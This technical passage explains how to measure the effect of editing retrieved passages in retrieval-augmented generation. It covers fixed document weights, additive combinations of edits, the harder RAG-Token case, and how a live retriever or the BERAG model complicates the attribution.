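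Separate runs also make it easy to calculate the effect of editing several passages at once. With fixed weights, the combined effect is the sum of the individual effects, so ten edited runs are enough to calculate the result for all 1,023 possible combinations of edits to ten passages. In a shared prompt, each combination needs its own run, because the effect of one edit can depend on the others. The calculation is less convenient for RAG-Token, because an edit can change the average at every token and these averages are multiplied together.

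Fixing the weights isolates the generator, but it does not reproduce what happens when someone corrects a document in a live collection. The retriever would then compute a new vector for the passage, and the passage might gain or lose weight or drop out of the top K. A developer who wants to know whether a correction will reach users should repeat the test with retrieval switched on. In BERAG, the generator computes the document weights from the passages. Unless the researcher freezes those weights, a single edit changes both the likelihood and the weights, and the researcher cannot tell which of them changed the answer's probability.
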